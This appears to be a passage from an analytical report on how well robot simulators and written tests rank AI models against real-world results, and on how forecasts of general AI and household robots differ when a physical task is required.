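- They continue to do so after developers have trained for the test.
- They match real success rates, if people use them to decide whether a robot is ready for a home and not just which robot is better.

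The first condition is about differences between models, so a correlation across tasks is not enough to meet it. *X2Real* (2026), for example, reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real results, but for a single model. This shows that tasks that are hard for the model in the simulator also tend to be hard for it in reality, but not that we could use simulated results to pick the better of two models.

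#### How well simulators rank models

Researchers have checked simulators more directly than written tests. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real trials of five robot models. It measured agreement partly with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. In tests with altered lighting and image quality, the simulator SIMPLER ranked one model second that was fourth on the real robot, which pushed two others down a place. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

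Averaged over several kinds of change, such as new layouts and reworded instructions, the correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. REALM's rose to 0.875 after the researchers gave the models a little extra training in the simulator.

In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), SIMPLER's order for another five models had a Kendall's τ of 0.60 with the real order, which means it put eight of the ten pairs in the right order. But a random order would do at least as well about 12% of the time.

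Other simulators have done much better. Five systems ranked in the same order on Hickok's simulated arm as on the real one, a match that had a 1 in 120 chance of occurring at random. *RoboWorld* (2026), which replaces the physical surroundings with a neural network, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with a real-world leaderboard of eight models. These results show that a substitute can meet the first condition, at least for simple tasks and the models tested.

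Hickok's simulator did not meet the condition about real success rates, because it overestimated every system's rate by 9 to 31 percentage points. GR00T N1.7, for example, succeeded 56% of the time in simulation and 24% of the time on the real arm. The gap arose partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock over. Hickok sensibly treats simulated success rates as an upper limit and relies only on comparisons between systems.

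A simulator's agreement with real results can also disappear when someone else tests a different set of models. *PolaRiS* (2025) reported that its simulator ranked models accurately after each had received brief extra training on simulated data. *SimFoundry* (2026), which presents a competing simulator, tested PolaRiS without that training. SimFoundry's own scores had an average linear correlation of 0.911 with real results, while the correlation for PolaRiS was more than 0.59 lower, or about 0.3 at best. SimFoundry's team had an interest in this result, and PolaRiS was not designed for use without the extra training. But a developer with a new model needs to know that its PolaRiS score will depend on that training.

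Simulator errors can make a robot model appear to fail a task it completed. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found that robot models sometimes placed a can correctly in a basket, but the simulator then flung it out. In one case, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second while the robot wasn't touching it. The software had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall, and it pushed the two apart in a single step. Correcting this error raised one model's successes from 89 to 98 out of 100. Across five models, the ranking in the corrected simulator followed the ranking on a real robot.

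#### Whether question scores predict robot control

The evidence about question-and-answer tests is scarcer and less encouraging. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine models that answer questions about images into robot controllers. They added the same small component to each model and trained them all the same way on robot data. In the Calvin simulator, the models that were better at answering questions were also better at controlling the robot. In two other simulators, SIMPLER and LIBERO, there was no apparent relation. In SIMPLER, the smallest model, Kosmos-2, succeeded 60% of the time, while the largest, a version of Qwen3-VL about 18 times its size, succeeded only 45% of the time.

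The study used no physical robots, and its models were small by the standards of late 2026. It also retrained every model to move, so the result may not apply to a model such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which directs a robot without retraining. When Hickok had four language models control the same arm with the same grasping software, their success rates ranged from 55% to 85%. If a written test predicted how these four models ranked, and then how the next four ranked, there would be a good case for using it in place of the arm.

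*VLM4VLA* also gives a reason to expect written tests to become less reliable measures of physical skill once developers train for them. Training one version of Qwen2.5-VL on questions about pictures of robots at work improved its score on such questions by 60%, but it then controlled a simulated robot no better than the original model did. A company could likewise train a model on written questions about kitchens and raise its score without its robot getting any better at making coffee.

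## Forecasts for text-based and physical general AI

Metaculus users have been forecasting two versions of general AI since 2020, and only the harder one requires a robot. The easier question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). The harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) by Matthew Barnett, who also defined a competent household robot on Manifold. Both require one unified system to meet every condition. The table compares them, using Manifold's copy of the harder question.

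| Ability | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that fool judges | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges do their best to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, and reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average |
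| Programming | Nothing | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark with the first answer |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions that a person could read |

The easier question involves no robot, but the system must read exam pages as images and play a video game from what appears on the screen. That makes the system closer to a computer-use agent than to a text-only chatbot.

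Older titles of the questions used "publicly known" instead of "publicly announced", and the harder question's title included "artificial general intelligence". The change to "publicly announced" makes little difference, because the harder question resolves to the first date on which someone publicly describes the system and its abilities.

The Ferrari condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because one successful demonstration is enough. Suppose the kit takes 500 steps and a robot gets each one right 99.1% of the time, counting retries. It would finish the car in only about 1% of attempts (0.991⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.011), but after 100 attempts its makers would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one finished car. To finish 95% of the time, as Barnett requires of a household robot, it could make only about one mistake per 10,000 steps. The condition also allows any "appropriate actuators",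 which mostly answers the objection about grippers.

### Conditions that current systems appear to meet

Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, which should satisfy the condition on the average. The 75% minimum in every subject is harder to confirm from an overall score. Meeting it also depends on the accuracy of the answer key, because if more than a quarter of a subject's official answers were wrong, an expert who answered every question correctly would score below 75%. Interview-level programming problems are far easier than the work coding agents now do, so a leading model would very probably meet the programming condition too.

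A Winograd schema tests common sense with an ambiguous pronoun. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to know that "it" means the trophy. Current models should manage this easily. They should also do very well on SAT mathematics. The limit on training data could still disqualify a model that is far better at mathematics than the condition requires, because a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams.

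Success on the two-hour Turing test is more doubtful. Judges may send pictures, and even GPT-6.2 Astra kept getting the same 2% or so of questions wrong on Humanity's First Exam. A judge who knew which kinds of picture it misreads could send more of those. People made more mistakes on the exam, so one wrong answer wouldn't reveal the machine, but an odd pattern of mistakes might. The machine would also have to hide abilities that exceed a person's, much as Turing's imaginary player spent 30 seconds on a sum and got it wrong.

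On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because the criteria include the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and require a unified system. These are sensible reasons. Even if a company had a unified system that could learn the game in 100 hours, it would still have to test the system on the game, and a company selling coding agents has no obvious reason to prioritize that.

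Current systems seem furthest from meeting the Ferrari condition. The best models in the real-arm tests by Leet and colleagues earned less than half of the available points. GPT-6 Astra did better elsewhere, including in assembly, but was very slow. That slowness would not matter here, since the question sets no time limit for building the car.

The forecasts are therefore partly about whether anyone will run the tests. A company could settle the harder question by credibly stating that its system can build a Ferrari, without having it build one in public, but someone would still have to be confident that it can.

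### How the dates have moved

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a median, the date by which they collectively give the event a 50% chance. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded the medians for October 2022. Longterm Wiki has a March 2026 copy of the harder question, and the other dates come from Metaculus.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
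|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Early 2025 | – | April 4, 2030 |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 15, 2027 | October 2033 |
| End of October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Around mid-2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| November 2026 | – | April 15, 2030 |

In early 2025, Metaculus's forecast date for general AI was April 2030. By that October it had slipped by three and a half years, but the latest forecast, from November 2026, is within two weeks of the date forecast in early 2025.

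The forecast date for the easier question, on weak AGI, has also moved later. When the Manifold market on weak AGI opened, the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025. By the end of October 2025, the median was October 17, 2027, almost exactly two years later.

The gap between the forecast dates for the two questions shrank from about 12 years in 2022 to five years and eight months at the end of October 2025, and then to three years and two months around mid-2026. Nearly all of the last change came from the forecast for the harder question moving earlier. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots or, just as plausibly, about the long Turing test.

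The uncertainty is also large compared with the gap between the two forecasts. In the mid-2026 snapshot, the middle range on Metaculus was September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. The two ranges overlap by 19 months.

### Why the robot may not explain the gap

The harder question requires a tougher Turing test, a broader exam and a programming test as well as the robotics task, so the three-year gap can't be read as the forecasters' estimate of how far robotics lags behind. The easier question also has conditions that the harder one lacks, so a system could build the Ferrari and pass all the harder question's other tests without having played *Montezuma's Revenge*.

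Extra conditions also delay the date even when none of them is especially hard, because one system has to meet them all. If two independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being within reach by the end of 2030, there is a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that both will be. With four such conditions, the chance is about 6%.

We can also work out how far this moves the median. Suppose that, from the start of 2027, the chance that a given condition remains out of reach halves every four years. The chance that a system can meet two such conditions after t years is

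P(t) = (1 − 2^(−t/4))²

which reaches 50% after about 7.1 years, in early 2034. With one condition, the median was the end of 2030. Adding a second condition of exactly the same difficulty therefore delays the median by just over three years, about as much as the whole gap on Metaculus in mid-2026.

Real conditions are correlated, since a better model or faster AI research would probably help with all of them. If a system always became able to meet both conditions at the same moment, the chance would stay at 50%. With partial overlap, which is more realistic, the chance is between 25% and 50%.

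Asking the same people the harder question with and without the Ferrari task would best isolate the robot's effect on forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included a question on advanced AI close to the version without it. That question kept the two-hour Turing test, the wide range of exam questions and the programming problems, but replaced the Ferrari task with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

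The tournament's superforecasters, who have a strong record in earlier forecasting competitions, gave a median of 2060, and its experts gave 2046. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus median for the question with the car was 2040. The superforecasters' date was thus 20 years later than the Metaculus date, and the experts' was six years later, although the tournament's question did not involve a robot.

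The Atari game is unlikely to be the reason, because Metaculus users expected a system to be able to play it by 2028. The groups were small (32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered), and the superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120. But the result shows that the difference between groups of forecasters can easily be much larger than the effect of requiring a robot.

### Forecasts for household robots

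In fall 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable and general household robot was August 2032, with a middle range of April 2029 to June 2038. That was about a year before the median for general AI, so forecasters did not expect housework to be the last skill AI would learn. Only 53 people had answered the household question, compared with about 1,800 for general AI.

Forecasts for other physical tasks had very different dates. The median among just 18 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale to the general public* (2024), which is about a robot that can change a baby's diaper, was July 2041. The median for a machine matching a kindergartner at building with LEGO was March 2027.

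The order makes sense if the main difficulty is how much harm a mistake can do. A robot that drops a LEGO brick can pick it up, but few parents would accept even a 1% chance of a robot dropping their baby. The diaper robot also has to be on sale to the public, so its date includes the time a company needs to make it safe enough to sell. A separate panel of 65 AI experts estimated that within ten years machines would take over 44% of the time people spend on housework, but only 28% of the time they spend on care.

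Manifold's traders were more optimistic than Metaculus forecasters about the same kind of household robot. In December 2025, they gave Barnett's household robot a 49% chance of arriving before 2030. The Metaculus forecast implies only about 30% by then, assuming the probability rises evenly between the forecast's lower limit of April 2029 and its median of August 2032.

The Manifold price is also a rough guide, because traders bet with play money and the price can move a lot. One trader asked why it had jumped from 40% to 60% since August. Another argued that home robots could be decades away because companies would first rent their machines to restaurants, shops and warehouses, where they would earn more. That may be right about the market, but a few well-documented robots in real homes could be enough to meet Manifold's conditions, which don't require most families to have a robot or even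 the public to be able to buy one.

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn from video would be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% the previous fall. They cited cheap Chinese manufacturing and progress in learning from video, and noted that many robots already cost less than $20,000. A robot could learn chores from video and still do them badly, so the forecast does not measure the chance of reliable housework.

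### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy experts and superforecasters. In its first round, in 2025, panelists considered three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, household robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, but they are slower than most people and need consistent surroundings and occasional human guidance. In the same scenario, AI does about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a working day.

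One critic argued that this was far too much progress for the slowest option, and pointed out that Metaculus didn't expect household robots until mid-2032. A survey co-author replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so those who expected less progress could still choose "slow", and added that some people thought the world had already reached that scenario.

The comparison with Metaculus is weak, because a robot that loads a dishwasher slowly and with occasional help would fail most of Barnett's conditions for a household robot. More seriously, each scenario combines software with robots, so a panelist who expected superb programming and clumsy housework had to give one answer for both. We can therefore learn very little about robots from the results.

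The critic and others also noticed that the panelists hadn't given probabilities. The survey asked them what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. A panelist could answer 28% whether they were almost certain of that share or only guessing. The institute had first reported these shares as probabilities but corrected the wording.

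In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question about general AI that excluded physical work; it covered robotics in a separate round. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists.

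The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does happen by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Without that condition, the experts' chance by 2050 is 40% (80% of 50%). They gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, which is 60% overall, so their overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

#### A much earlier forecast without a robot

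In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

The expert panel gave roughly a 20% chance of its version of general AI by 2039 (80% of 25%). The lowest figure from Lifland and colleagues is higher, even though it is for a date 11 years earlier. Neither forecast requires the AI to have a body. Lifland and colleagues set a higher standard of skill, but they set no limit on cost and do not require a panel to agree.

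Part of the difference is timing. The panel answered in April and May. Lifland and colleagues wrote after the AI evaluation organization METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

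Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but objects that it concerns only AI research. An AI that is excellent at improving AI might still lack the data it needs to master other fields. This strong objection applies especially well to robots, because a company can run more experiments on its own software overnight but has to collect data about wet plates in real kitchens. Better AI research could reduce how much data a robot needs, but METR's estimate doesn't show by how much.

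Recent experience favors the earlier dates for desk work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The panel's own short-term forecasts also underestimated progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

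These are good reasons to think 2050 is too late a forecast for non-physical general AI. They are much weaker evidence about robots, because forecasters who underestimated AI progress in programming may not have underestimated progress in physical tasks such as laundry.

#### How much the wording matters

The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades, even when every definition includes physical work. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines would be able to do all human work. The median forecast was 2047 when the question asked about every human task and 2116 when it asked about every human occupation. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later.

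The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were similarly sensitive to the definition. Their median forecast for a system that passed the four tests was 2060, but in a survey afterward they gave a 13% chance of general AI by 2070. That survey defined general AI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or that transformed the world just as profoundly. Human labor includes physical work, so the need for a body may explain part of the difference, as may the requirement that the AI be cheap.

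The table compares these effects with the gap on Metaculus.

| Comparison | What differed | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general and general AI on Metaculus, mid-2026 | Several conditions, including the robot | 3 years |
| Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The people | 14 years |
| Metaculus users and tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | The people, the method and some conditions | 20 years, with the later date for the question without a robot |
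| AI researchers on all tasks and all occupations, 2023 | The wording | 69 years |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of requiring a body, so that effect could be large. But two dates for general AI may also differ because of who gave them or exactly what was asked, so both are worth checking before attributing the difference to robotics.

### Bets with and without cooking

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, has proposed bets with and without a physical task. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that general AI would not exist in 2029. He suggested five tests:

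- follow a film and explain what is happening
- read a novel and answer questions about its plot and characters
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk, who did not take up the offer, would have won if AI passed any three of the five tests, so a system with no body could have won the bet for him without cooking. If AI had an independent 50% chance of passing each test, it would pass at least three 50% of the time. If cooking were impossible and the other odds stayed the same, that would fall to 31%. Under a rule like Metaculus's, which requires every condition to be met, an impossible cooking test would reduce the chance to zero.

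Marcus's 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, has ten tasks and drops cooking. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. That is still not easy, because three of the tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Even if AI can do the other seven, it must also do at least one of these three.

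### What the forecasts imply for text interfaces

The forecast for household robots limits how soon we can expect a text interface to be good enough for physical work, though none of the forecasts above is directly about that. A robot that met the standard for housework would count as a household robot even if a language model controlled it by writing its movements as text, so text control can't reach that standard before the first household robot does. Anyone who thinks there is a 50% chance of such a robot by August 2032 should give text control at most a 50% chance by then, and less if they think another design might get there first.

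For the model Ferrari task, the question doesn't specify how the AI controls its hands, so a system that wrote every movement as text could qualify if it met the other conditions. It could also think for a minute before each screw and fail 99 times before completing one kit. A text-controlled system could therefore plausibly build the car well before people would trust it with household chores such as loading a dishwasher.
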